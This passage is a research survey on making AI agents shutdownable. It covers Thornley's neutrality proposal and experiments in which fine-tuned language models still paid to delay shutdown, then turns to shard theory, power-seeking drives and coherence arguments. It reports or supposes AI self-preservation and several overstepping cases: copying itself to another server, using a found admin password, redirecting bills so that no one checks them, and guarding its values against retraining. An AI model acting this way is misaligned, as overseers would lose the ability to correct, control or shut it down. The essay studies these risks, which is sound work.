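The rest of the formula gives a higher reward for whichever length the agent has chosen less often. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in all four runs so far. On the fifth run, choosing the long one again would multiply its reward by 0.9² = 0.81, while choosing the short one would multiply it by 0.9⁻² = 1.23. Because every run looks the same to the agent, it can't tell which length it has chosen less often, so it does best by choosing at random and then collecting as much as it can. *Towards shutdownable agents via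 stochastic choice* shows that an agent following the best policy for this reward satisfies POST.

The experiments score agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. The agents in the first experiments learned to do well on both.

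Those agents learned each grid separately. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them on grids they had not seen. The networks scored about 0.75 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness. On these new grids, they were 11% more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward under one algorithm and 18% more useful under the other, although the ordinary networks did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the neutral networks from memorising the training grids.

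They then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written problems. Each problem offered a good and a bad short option, and a good and a bad long one. On 500 new problems about different tasks, both models almost always avoided the bad options and chose the good short option and the good long one about equally often.

A harder test used problems unlike any in training. The models could now accept a lower score for every lifespan in exchange for a better chance of a long one. This trade always raised the expected score, as it did for the paperclip maker.

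| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Share of problems where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

This is encouraging, because nobody had trained the models on choices like these, and the change was in the direction expected from Thornley's argument. Llama started below 50% and moved further away from it, so a general drift towards randomness does not fully explain the change. But a neutral agent should never give something up to delay shutdown, and these models still did so more than a fifth of the time. If they always gave their most likely answer, they would almost never do this, but they would also stop choosing at random between short and long runs.

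*Towards shutdownable agents* also tests whether the models learned the right rule. When delaying shutdown improved the score for every lifespan, a neutral model should have delayed it, and Qwen tended to. Llama tended to avoid delaying it even then, so it may have learned something closer to a rule against influencing shutdown at all. After training in an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer 47% of the time, down from 91%. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions that stated the probabilities and scores, and no model had a real off-switch. The main practical hope is that neutrality will be easier to teach than good values, because a lifespan is easy to observe and the rule is simple. Nobody has yet compared how well the two generalise.

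### Agents that listen to requests

Neutrality would be less important if capable agents were going to shut down on request anyway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) argues that Thornley's theorems don't rule this out, because they leave out the request. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers to eat it, but once Thorstad tells him to drop it, he prefers to drop it. An agent may similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop.

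A request can change what the agent believes. Suppose it expects to do 10 units of good by carrying on, counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, and puts the chance of one at 0.1%. Carrying on is then worth about 9 units. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth

(0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 1,000) = −40.5,

and the agent wants to shut down. Thornley's theorem still applies, but it now predicts that the agent will help. A request can also affect the agent more directly. If it cares about respecting people's wishes, it won't be indifferent between tampering with the button after a request and leaving it alone, so it fails the sixth condition of the theorem.

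Thornley argues that it may be hard to build an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that this is far from showing that the agent would go on to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He compares it to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. This is a fair objection to using the theorems as evidence that catastrophe is likely, but a weaker objection to the proposal itself, which is meant as a safeguard in case an agent cares about paperclips and not about people. Such an agent would learn from a request only that someone was about to interrupt its work.

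Thorstad also objects to how much usefulness the safeguard sacrifices. If an agent can collect one coin in a short run or several in a long one, an ordinary agent will press the button that extends the run. A neutral agent will press it only half the time, even if the longer run contains a thousand coins. In deployment, it would not choose at random, but it would still refuse to give up anything for a longer run, and the user of the thieving agent gave up about $97 in expectation. Some of this loss is deliberate, since it leaves people to decide how long the agent runs. The size of the rest depends on how often an agent does worse work because it ignores the risk of an early shutdown, which nobody has yet measured outside simple tests.

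In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also argue for incomplete preferences, but they focus on gaps in people's preferences. They study an assistance game, in which a robot tries to do what a person wants but must learn this from the person's choices. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may switch it off. Deferring is always best for the robot if the person is fully rational, but it may not be if the person makes mistakes, especially if the robot is too sure that it knows what they want.

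Suppose someone has to say which of two chatbot answers is better but can't compare them. They might pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A robot that assumes complete preferences will treat the change as an error, see the person as unreliable, and have less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to report that two options are incomparable, and that the robot should be able to represent this. The gaps in the robot's preferences would then match those in the person's, and need not involve the robot's own lifespan.

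Their solution to the shutdown problem gives up continuity instead. Like Thorstad, they make the value of shutting down depend on what the person has asked for, but they give that instruction absolute priority, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying it. An agent that followed this rule strictly would sacrifice any amount of useful work for the slightest reduction in its chance of disobeying. Its task would affect its choice only between options with exactly the same chance of disobeying. Thornley's agent has the opposite weakness, because it would not spend a cent to repair a broken off-switch.

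## The case that AI systems will act on many context-dependent drives

Thornley's proposal relies on developers deciding where the gaps in an agent's preferences should go. Alex Turner and fellow alignment researcher Quintin Pope expect ordinary training to produce a much less orderly agent, with many learned drives that each influence behaviour only in the kinds of context that activate them. They call these drives shards, and shard theory is their account of how shards form in people and perhaps in AI systems.

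### How rewards could create drives

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then working, uses friendship as an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more easily in similar situations, and eventually the person has a friendship shard.

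Pope and Turner also describe a baby who likes juice. At first the baby has only a reflex to grab juice that is in view. One day the baby happens to turn round, sees juice and drinks it. The reward strengthens turning round as well as grabbing, at least when the baby believes there is juice behind. After many steps like this, the reflex grows into a drive that uses what the baby knows about the world. The drive is towards juice, not towards reward. Pope makes a similar point about GPT-4 in an interview with Filan (2023). OpenAI trained GPT-4 to reduce its errors in predicting text, but Pope doesn't think that reducing those errors is its goal.

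A baby with juice on one side and a friendly adult on the other could turn back and forth forever. This would earn very little of either reward, so learning favours some way of settling on a plan. Pope and Turner describe the active shards as bidding for plans. The juice shard makes the baby more likely to adopt plans that it expects to lead to juice, and other shards push for other plans. Most shards are too simple to count as agents, although *Shard Theory*, an introductory page on LessWrong, suggests that large networks could contain some sophisticated enough to negotiate with each other.

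Drives can also affect which plans an agent thinks of. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters carrying her out, and probably not of an explosion that throws her body clear. Pope treats this effect on which plans come to mind as one part of having values, and the ability to compare plans as another.

Shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no agreed rule for combining bids. In the simplest version, an agent in context *c* would give each plan *p* the score

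w₁(c) × v₁(p) + w₂(c) × v₂(p) + …,

where v₁(p) is how strongly the first drive favours the plan and w₁(c) is how active that drive is in the context. If the weights never changed, this sum would be a utility function and the agent would be coherent. The weights do change, however, and this can make the agent work against itself.

An assistant might have separate drives to finish tasks and to please users. During a meeting with a user tomorrow, it could either keep fixing a program, which scores 4 for tasks and 1 for users, or write a friendly progress report, which scores 1 for tasks and 4 for users. When the assistant is alone, its task drive has a weight of 3 and its user drive a weight of 1, so it prefers fixing the program by 13 to 7. When a user is present, the weights are reversed and it prefers the report by 13 to 7. Working alone tonight, the assistant might pay a small amount to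 commit itself to fixing the program during the meeting. Tomorrow it would pay again to get out of the commitment. It would then write the report, which it would have done without paying anything.

A network that Turner and colleagues trained to steer a mouse through mazes behaved a little as if it had context-dependent drives. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how far away each was. Turner had predicted that the network would learn both tendencies. The team suspected that its priorities changed with the mouse's position in the maze, though they accepted that some cleverly chosen utility function might explain everything it did.

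### The hot mess hypothesis

If training does produce bundles of drives, they might become less orderly as AI systems get smarter, as *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) argues. It reasons that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal tightly constrains a system's behaviour, and that this constraint should become harder to satisfy as systems become more intelligent and therefore more complex, because complex systems are harder to control. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, but they pursue inconsistent goals and constantly sabotage themselves. Sohl-Dickstein also observed that when language models misbehaved, they were almost always doing something poorly thought out that might change with the wording of the prompt, rather than pursuing some other clear goal.

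To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence (one person both made a list and did some sorting). He asked the coherence group how well a single fixed utility function could explain each one's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far it was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis.

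On average, the smarter entries got lower ratings for coherence. This was true among living creatures, among institutions and among machine learning models. The models also seemed far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. But while the raters largely agreed about intelligence, they often disagreed wildly about coherence, so they may not all have been answering the same question. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. (In 2026, researchers tested a related idea by measuring error incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs.)

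Some critics thought that the raters had mistaken simplicity for coherence. An oak tree is easy to describe, but it wouldn't pull a lever that dispensed water even if it needed water. A thermostat seems to have a single consistent goal, but only in the narrow setting its makers had in mind. Smarter creatures do more kinds of things in more kinds of places, which makes it harder for observers to work out their goals. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, and only seem less so because they do more things that we don't understand. Sohl-Dickstein had raised a similar worry himself.

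The list of institutions also has a selection problem. An institution can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, and one that is neither probably won't be listed. Cleverness and single-mindedness could therefore appear negatively correlated among famous institutions even if they are unrelated among institutions in general.

A more basic objection is that a system can become more dangerous even as it becomes less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of it applied coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effectiveness of 50. People are less coherent than amoebas by the survey's standards, but they kill enormous numbers of amoebas by pouring bleach down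 drains, usually without having any goal that involves amoebas.

Market competition also selects for the product of the two numbers, so a very intelligent system that keeps undoing its own work might lose to a less intelligent one that doesn't. Developers can change an AI much more easily than evolution can change a brain, so the incoherence of human minds may be a poor guide to how much incoherence engineers will tolerate in AI.

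Sohl-Dickstein concluded that AI accidents are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than a takeover by a machine with one fixed goal, and that incoherence should be obvious throughout a system's development. His survey is weak evidence for either conclusion. His argument from complexity is better, but it supports only the claim that the smartest systems will fall short of perfect coherence. Most people who worry about AI takeover could accept that claim, since a sufficiently capable system might need only a human level of coherence to take over the world.

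### What the assistant would want

Whether an AI system with many drives would seek power depends on which drives it has and when they are active. The assistant with drives related to tasks, users and rules, for example, might or might not seek power.

The simplest possibility is that every drive favours survival. A switched-off assistant finishes no tasks, pleases no users and follows no rules. If this is a loss under all three drives, the total favours survival whenever at least one of them is active, whatever their weights. The assistant can therefore have a consistent reason to stay on even if its choices about meetings and progress reports are inconsistent.

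A drive gives an AI system a reason to resist being switched off only if it affects plans that reach far enough ahead. Suppose an assistant's drive to please users is little more than a habit of being warm to whoever is typing. That habit would give the assistant no reason to care about users who might turn up next week, so it wouldn't lead the assistant to resist being switched off between conversations. Shard theory predicts that many drives start out as habits like this, and that the drives that influence planning develop from them.

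Drives might also favour power in some contexts and not in others. When the assistant works alone, its task drive dominates and it rents ten extra computers a day. Every Friday morning, a user looks at the bill and complains, which activates the assistant's drive to please users, and it cancels all the extra computers. If it starts renting again each Monday, it will never have more than 40 extra computers, however many years it runs. If the user looked at the bill only once a year and the assistant rented computers every day, it could have more than 3,600 before the user complained. Some gains would also remain after the complaint. For example, if the assistant had copied itself onto someone else's server on Tuesday, it might be unable to delete the copy on Friday.

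The third possibility is that one drive opposes gaining power. Suppose the assistant has found an administrator's password that would help it finish a job. Using the password scores 6 for tasks, 1 for users and −10 for rules. With equal weights the total is −3, so the assistant doesn't use it. But if the job were important enough to score 12 for tasks, the total would be +3 and the assistant would use it. Giving the rules drive a veto would be more reliable, because the assistant would then not use the password however important the job was. If the rules included accepting shutdown, the same veto could stop the assistant from resisting shutdown, however high resisting scored on its other drives.

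A veto works only if the drive behind it is active when the veto is needed. Perhaps the assistant learned its rules from examples about passwords, then found an obscure setting that gives it the same access without one. If nothing about the setting activates the rule drive, the original score becomes +7 and the assistant goes ahead. It still has the drive its developers wanted, and would still refuse to use the password.

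### Power as a drive of its own

Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, argued in 2024 that training could also create a drive for power itself, not just for power as a means to other things. People will train AI agents to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money, access or computing time. Each time an agent succeeds this way, training strengthens whatever led it to do so. The agent could end up seeking power for its own sake and not just for its user's benefit. In a more cautious version of the argument, also posted by Turner, this has only a "decent chance" of happening.

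Turner expects a weak form of such a drive to be annoying and wasteful but not dangerous. An agent might reserve slightly more computing time than it needed, or negotiate so aggressively that it ruined its user's relationships with suppliers. An agent with a strong form might copy itself to other computers "just in case", and explain, perhaps sincerely, that this would help it serve its user. It could do this without a secret long-term goal, and even if it cared a great deal about people.

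A commenter on the essay *Intrinsic power seeking* objected that it describes only the familiar instrumental incentive. The commenter argued that a good agent keeps some savings and takes precautions without always knowing what they will be for, just as people buy insurance. On this view, any agent has to stop asking why it is doing something at some point and do it. A muscle contracts when it gets the signal, but nobody concludes that people want muscle contractions for their own sake.

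Someone else sent this objection to Turner and paraphrased the reply. According to the paraphrase, the circuits strengthened by training produce power-seeking directly rather than to serve some broader plan, so the agent as a whole has an intrinsic desire for power. Another reader thought the practical difference might be one of degree, with the agent tending to seek too much power because gaining power had so often worked before.

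The two accounts make different predictions about a task for which extra power is useless. Suppose the assistant has to proofread one page, has all the computing time it could use, and knows that it will keep nothing afterwards. An agent that wanted power only as a means would have no reason to ask for more, but one with a drive for power might ask anyway. The essay's own predictions are less useful for distinguishing the two accounts. Turner predicted that AI agents would be easy to steer towards power and would seek it in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan. The first reader thought that both predictions were already true, and that a flexible agent with ordinary instrumental incentives would be expected to behave this way.

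An agent can have a drive for power without pursuing power effectively. The assistant could have a fourth drive, for computing power, and still cancel everything on Fridays. But that drive would make the assistant more dangerous, because it could be active even when no task called for more computing power, and it would add to the votes that the rule drive had to outweigh.

### From many drives to one

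An assistant that can plan may notice what happens every Friday and, while its task drive is in control, could arrange for the bill to go to someone who never reads it. Similarly, people who are trying to eat well avoid walking past a sweet shop. Their drive for sweets then has fewer chances to influence what they do and gets fewer rewards to keep it strong. Drives that affect long-term planning should tend to gain influence over drives that only react.

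In one of Turner's stories, this process ends in a single utility function. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how someone might train an AI to make a lot of diamonds. (Turner picked diamonds as a simple test of whether people can give an AI a chosen value, so the outcome counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone.) The AI develops shards for diamonds, power, reward, games and human approval. The power shard grows stronger because seeking power keeps working, while the other shards counteract its growth. Once the AI understands how training changes it, it sets up tripwires that will restore an earlier version of itself if its values change too much.

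At this stage the AI still makes mistakes. It might stop to look at nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 others, when it could have acquired those first and looked at the nearby ones later. A more consistent policy would better satisfy both its drive to see diamonds and its drive to have them, so the AI rewrites itself. Turner calls this a values handshake. It gives the AI one stable utility function that is active in every context. On this account, shard theory describes how an agent's values begin and does not imply that they stay divided.

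In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could predict the terms of the handshake. He pointed out that many people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but could drop a bomb that killed as many. Someone who noticed this conflict might decide to care more about distant strangers or less about the people in front of them. The strongest feeling doesn't always win, since someone who loves mocking their opponents may stop because of a faint unease. Turner replied by pointing to the parts of the story where the AI protects its values and its shards bargain, and said that a bigger danger was that the diamond shard might not form properly.

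Ngo describes another route in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematises its values when it comes to see them as special cases of something simpler and broader. Utilitarians, for example, start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, including a dislike of lying and a concern for fairness, but end up caring mainly about total welfare. A utilitarian who once valued honesty for its own sake may then lie whenever it seems useful. Ngo worries that an AI which values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources could systematise these into gaining power over the world. In shard theory's terms, a coalition of shards could leave others with almost no influence.

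Ngo thinks the change could be less harmful if an AI systematised obedience and human morality into doing what people would have wanted on reflection. An AI systematising its values has to balance simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping the values it already has. Ngo expects early human-level AI to be more conservative than people, because large neural networks have more room than brains for complicated values. Training can also narrow values. If money is the only resource available during training, a general desire for resources might shrink to a desire for money.

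In the comments, a reader asked why an agent that cares about several things would replace them with a simpler value, when it could use that value as a shortcut and keep checking that it was still getting what it cared about. For example, an agent that loved Alice and Bob might try to improve the whole economy for their sake without starting to love the economy. Ngo replied that many values are not clear enough to check against. Someone who cares about honesty and kindness may have no settled view of what counts as lying, or of what to do when the two conflict, and working this out can change the values themselves. Another reader suggested that the agent could learn an exception for each conflict as it came up, as chess players do with their rules of thumb.

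Ngo's argument is most convincing where an agent's values are vague. The assistant's drive to please users may be vague, because users often want one thing now and something else later. The argument is less convincing where a drive is clear but inconvenient, like a rule against using other people's passwords.

### Whether restraint would survive

If drives unify by bargaining, the ones that restrain the assistant may be able to protect themselves. Suppose its drives could agree on either of two new policies, and each drive scores them as follows:

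| | Tasks | Users | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cautious policy | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Ruthless policy | 14 | 7 | 1 |

The ruthless policy has the highest total, but the rule drive does worse under it than it would with no agreement. If every drive has to benefit, only the cautious policy is possible. Some researchers make a related argument about contracts between subagents. Under the cautious policy, the assistant would become more coherent and still respect rules, much as Thorstad can be perfectly coherent and still refuse to rob a bank.

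Turner's handshake, however, includes only the shards active at the time, and mainly benefits the most powerful and reflective ones. If the assistant rewrites itself late at night, in the middle of a difficult job, the rule drive may be inactive. Nothing would then stop the assistant from adopting the ruthless policy, which the other two drives both prefer. A drive that has only ever worked as a reflex might lose out even when active, because it would not influence the assistant's plans for its own future.

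An agreement could also weaken the rule drive by replacing its veto with a finite penalty. Under the continuity axiom, an agent will accept a small enough chance of any bad outcome to get something it wants. If the new utility function counts breaking a rule as a loss of 1,000 units and finishing a job early as a gain of 2, the assistant will accept a risk of up to 0.2% of breaking the rule to finish a job early. That risk may be quite safe for one job, but an assistant that took it on a thousand jobs would have about an 86% chance of breaking the rule at least once.

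However, an agent that understands its own drives has reason to protect them. Turner argues that reflective agents try to avoid situations that would exploit flaws in their values, because they judge those situations by their current values. An assistant that cared about rules while planning would see that a late-night rewrite might remove that concern, and could postpone it until morning.

Much may therefore depend on how widely the restraining drive applies before the assistant becomes able to rewrite itself. In Turner's story, every reward involves diamonds, so training makes the diamond shard active in almost every situation, and it comes to dominate. Developers could try to do the same for rules by making them matter in nearly every task, including those where nobody seems to be watching.

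## Must an agent with incomplete or cyclic preferences accept avoidable losses?

The pressures towards coherence will fill gaps in an agent's preferences only if the gaps cause losses. In the 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argued that the gaps need not cause losses.

### What the theorems prove

Thornley challenged the second step of the standard argument, the inference that an agent must be coherent if it avoids dominated strategies. People in AI safety had often written as if mathematicians had proved this step. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them proved it.

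- *Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem* links the four axioms to expected utility. It takes the probabilities as given and has nothing to do with losses.
- *Savage's theorem* derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences too, but it also starts from axioms about preferences and has nothing to do with losses.
- *Dutch book arguments* do concern guaranteed losses, but they show only that an agent's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, and they put no limits on its preferences.
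- *The complete class theorem* shows that a policy for responding to observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of positive probabilities. It assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so assumed that an agent without cyclic preferences must rank all options in a single order.

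Shah replied in the comments with a small theorem. If an agent has a price for every switch between two states of the world, and it never loses money through a series of switches that returns it to where it started, then its preferences cannot be cyclic. For example, if it would pay $2 to go from X to Y and $3 to go from Y to Z, it must demand at least $5 to go back from Z to X. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem about avoidable losses, but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. Shah had already noted that giving the agent a price for every switch implicitly assumes completeness.

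Shah and Thornley eventually agreed about the mathematics, but Shah still thought Thornley was using an odd definition of "coherence theorem", because anyone who summarises a theorem in English leaves out some of its assumptions. He would rather people highlighted the assumption that the AI has goals at all.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also commented on *There are no coherence theorems*, calling its title plainly wrong because the theorems are real and concern a kind of coherence. He found completeness reasonable, thought the case against it weak, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system that lacked it. His complaint about the title is fair, but it doesn't fix the second step. His request for an example is harder to answer. Thornley's neutral agent, which has preferential gaps between short lives and long ones, is an attempt to provide one, but nobody has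 yet built a powerful version.

### A loss the agent can take or leave

Even without a theorem, a money pump might show that preference gaps lead to avoidable losses. Ruth Chang suggested the best-known one, and Gustafsson analyses it in detail. Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg (A). It has no preference between the egg and a wedding album (B), or between the album and the egg minus a dollar (A−), but it prefers A to A−. It knows in advance that it will face up to two choices, which decision theorists call nodes.

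1. At the first node, the agent can keep A or trade it for B. It has no preference, so it may do either.
2. If it traded, it reaches the second node, where it can keep B or trade it for A−. Again it has no preference and may do either.

An agent that trades both times has followed a dominated strategy, because it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. But its preferences didn't require either trade. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences wanted to make every trade, whereas this agent could have stopped at either node without going against any preference. Gustafsson calls a pump like this non-forcing and points out that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the trader may end up only swapping an album for an egg.

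If the agent settles such choices by tossing a coin, it will keep A half the time, end up with B a quarter of the time, and still lose a dollar the remaining quarter of the time. Thornley suggests preventing this with a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up A for B will then refuse A−, because A− is worse than A. It has no preference between A− and B, so refusing does not go against its preferences.

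Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it can predict its later choices and take them into account. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to choose Z. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this choice would not have turned down X.

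The assumptions about knowledge and foresight are reasonable here, because an agent that loses through ignorance might not do better with complete preferences. The assumption of transitivity is more restrictive and excludes agents with cyclic preferences.

### A pump that forces the agent to pay

Gustafsson has a stronger argument. It begins with a principle of precaution. Trading at the first node might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A. The agent should therefore keep A. This principle protects the agent from the pump above, but it makes the agent vulnerable to another. The agent again starts with the egg, and receives each of these offers only if it has refused the ones before:

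1. pay $1 to keep the egg and end the offers
2. pay $2 to keep the egg and end the offers
3. swap the egg for the album
4. swap the egg for the album and pay $1

If it refuses all four, it keeps the egg and all its money.

The agent reasons backwards from the fourth offer, which it might accept because it has no preference between the egg and the album less $1. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting the album at a cost of $1 when it could have had it for nothing, and cannot lead to anything it prefers to the album. As a precaution, it would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and it might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 for the egg instead of $1, and cannot lead to anything it prefers to the egg less $1. So the agent accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep an egg it already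 owned.

Thornley's rule blocks this pump as well. An agent that has turned down the album when it was free will not later accept it at a cost of $1. The agent therefore doesn't need to guard against that loss, so it can refuse to pay and end up with either the egg or the album.

Gustafsson considers a similar rule, which is to stick to a plan unless you prefer to depart from it, and accepts that requiring agents to follow it would block the argument. But Gustafsson objects that a choice should depend only on the options still available. By the fourth offer, the agent can no longer get the album for free, and it has no preference between its two remaining options, so choosing either would not be irrational.

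This may be right about rationality, but a prediction about AI depends on which choice the agent would actually make. If both choices are rational, an agent that reliably refuses is rational and loses nothing. Gustafsson's principle of precaution requires an agent to pay even if it is certain that it would make the harmless choice later. A designer would have no reason to build this principle into a machine, and training that penalised waste would tend to remove it.

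Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best money pumps against cyclic preferences. These extra assumptions need not hold for an agent with a good memory.

### Choosing between whole plans

Thornley's rule needs refinement to deal with luck. Suppose an agent turns down a guaranteed $5 for a gamble on a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets $20, and if it lands tails, the agent can choose between $1 and nothing. After tails, both options are worse than the $5 the agent turned down, so the rule forbids both, even though the gamble was sensible.

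In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen avoids this problem by having the agent compare whole plans, including what it would do after each outcome of the coin flip. Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* for choosing from a single set of options. The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another. It then eliminates any remaining option if it is indifferent between that option and an eliminated one.

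For example, an agent might prefer a fresh apple to a bruised one, be indifferent between the bruised apple and a pear, and have no preference between the fresh apple and the pear. Strong Maximality eliminates the bruised apple, and then the pear because the agent is indifferent between the two.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies Strong Maximality to a series of choices. At each choice, the agent identifies which of its remaining plans Strong Maximality allows. It may follow any of these, except one that was worse than another acceptable plan when both were available. This exception only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to do something it disprefers.

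In an example adapted from Petersen's discussion with readers, an agent will collect two prizes. It first chooses between a concert ticket and a restaurant voucher with $1 attached. It then chooses between a concert ticket with $1 attached and a restaurant voucher. It has no preference between tickets and vouchers, and an extra dollar doesn't change that.

| First choice | Second choice | What the agent ends up with |
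|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Ticket + $1 | Two tickets and $1 |
| Ticket | Voucher | One ticket and one voucher |
| Voucher + $1 | Ticket + $1 | One ticket, one voucher and $2 |
| Voucher + $1 | Voucher | Two vouchers and $1 |

The plan in the second row is worse than the one in the third because it leads to the same prizes without the $2. The agent has no preference among the other three plans and may follow any of them. If it takes the ticket first, it must then take the second ticket, although it would otherwise have no preference between two tickets plus $1 and one of each prize. If it takes the voucher first, it may choose either prize next.

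Petersen proves that this rule prevents avoidable losses whichever of several planning methods an agent uses. The results cover losses that the agent's preferences force on it, losses they merely permit, and missed gains.

| How the agent plans | If it knows what each choice leads to | If chance is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: picks an acceptable plan at each step, without asking whether it will stick to it | No avoidable losses | No avoidable losses, if the probability of an event never depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
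| Sophisticated: predicts its later choices and works backwards | No avoidable losses | No avoidable losses |
| Resolute: picks a plan at the start and keeps to it | No avoidable losses | No avoidable losses |

The condition on naive agents matters only in unusual cases, such as when someone predicts the agent's choices and decides what to offer it accordingly. Naive agents with complete preferences have the same limitation.

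Sophisticated agents need a way to handle later choices between options when they prefer neither. Petersen has them treat each way such a choice could go as a separate version of the problem and compare the results. This rule is enough to protect them from avoidable losses, unlike Bradley's original rule. Resolute agents are the easiest case because they never depart from a plan that was acceptable at the start. Petersen does not give a separate proof for them.

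An agent that considers only its current choice does less well. If it applies Strong Maximality and has no cycle containing a strict preference, nobody can force it into a loss when chance isn't involved. It may still make choices that lead to one, as the owner of the egg might.

### How a gap can become a cycle

An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses, but some ways of handling the gaps are bad. In one of Francis and Gustafsson's examples, someone has no preference between being a lawyer and being a poet, even if one job pays a dollar more. They can choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first makes them a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The second makes them a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar either way.

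If they compare the gambles separately for heads and for tails, they have no preference in either case and may pass up the dollar. Francis and Gustafsson argue that they should take the second gamble, because it offers the same chance of each career and more money. An agent with several utility functions will take the second gamble if every function gives some value to the dollar and the agent calculates each gamble's expected value on every function before comparing the gambles.

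Comparing gambles case by case can even produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a roll of a die decides the person's career:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Lawyer + $1 | Poet | Lawyer |
| Gamble 2 | Lawyer | Lawyer + $1 | Poet |
| Gamble 3 | Poet | Lawyer | Lawyer + $1 |

Suppose they prefer one gamble to another whenever it gives a better result on some rolls and never a worse one. Because of the gap in their preferences between careers, they will then have cyclic preferences between the gambles, preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2, gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, although all three offer exactly the same chances.

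### Foresight does not rescue a cyclic agent

The coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. Foresight protects them from a trader who simply leads them round the circle. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), by Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz, describes a pump that works anyway. The coffee drinker has a cup with one lump and knows that they will receive these offers, each only if they have refused the ones before:

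1. pay a penny to keep the cup and end the offers
2. swap it for a cup with two lumps
3. swap it for a cup with three lumps

The agent would accept the third offer, because they prefer three lumps to one. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave them with three lumps, and they prefer two, so they would accept the second offer. This means that refusing the first offer would leave them with two lumps. They prefer one lump to two, even with a penny less, so they accept the first offer and pay the penny. They could have kept the same one-lump cup for free by refusing all three offers.

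Earlier pumps of this type relied on the assumption that an agent would still trust itself to choose sensibly after doing something foolish. The new pump does not need this assumption, because at each point an agent that looks ahead should make the choice that ends the trading. If the agent's preferences stay the same however much it has already paid, Gustafsson can extend the pump until the agent pays over a million dollars.

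The coffee drinker could avoid all this by deciding to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision. But at the third offer, they would have to keep one lump while preferring three. An agent with gaps never has to act against its preferences in this way to follow Thornley's rule, and this is the most important difference between gaps and cycles in this dispute.

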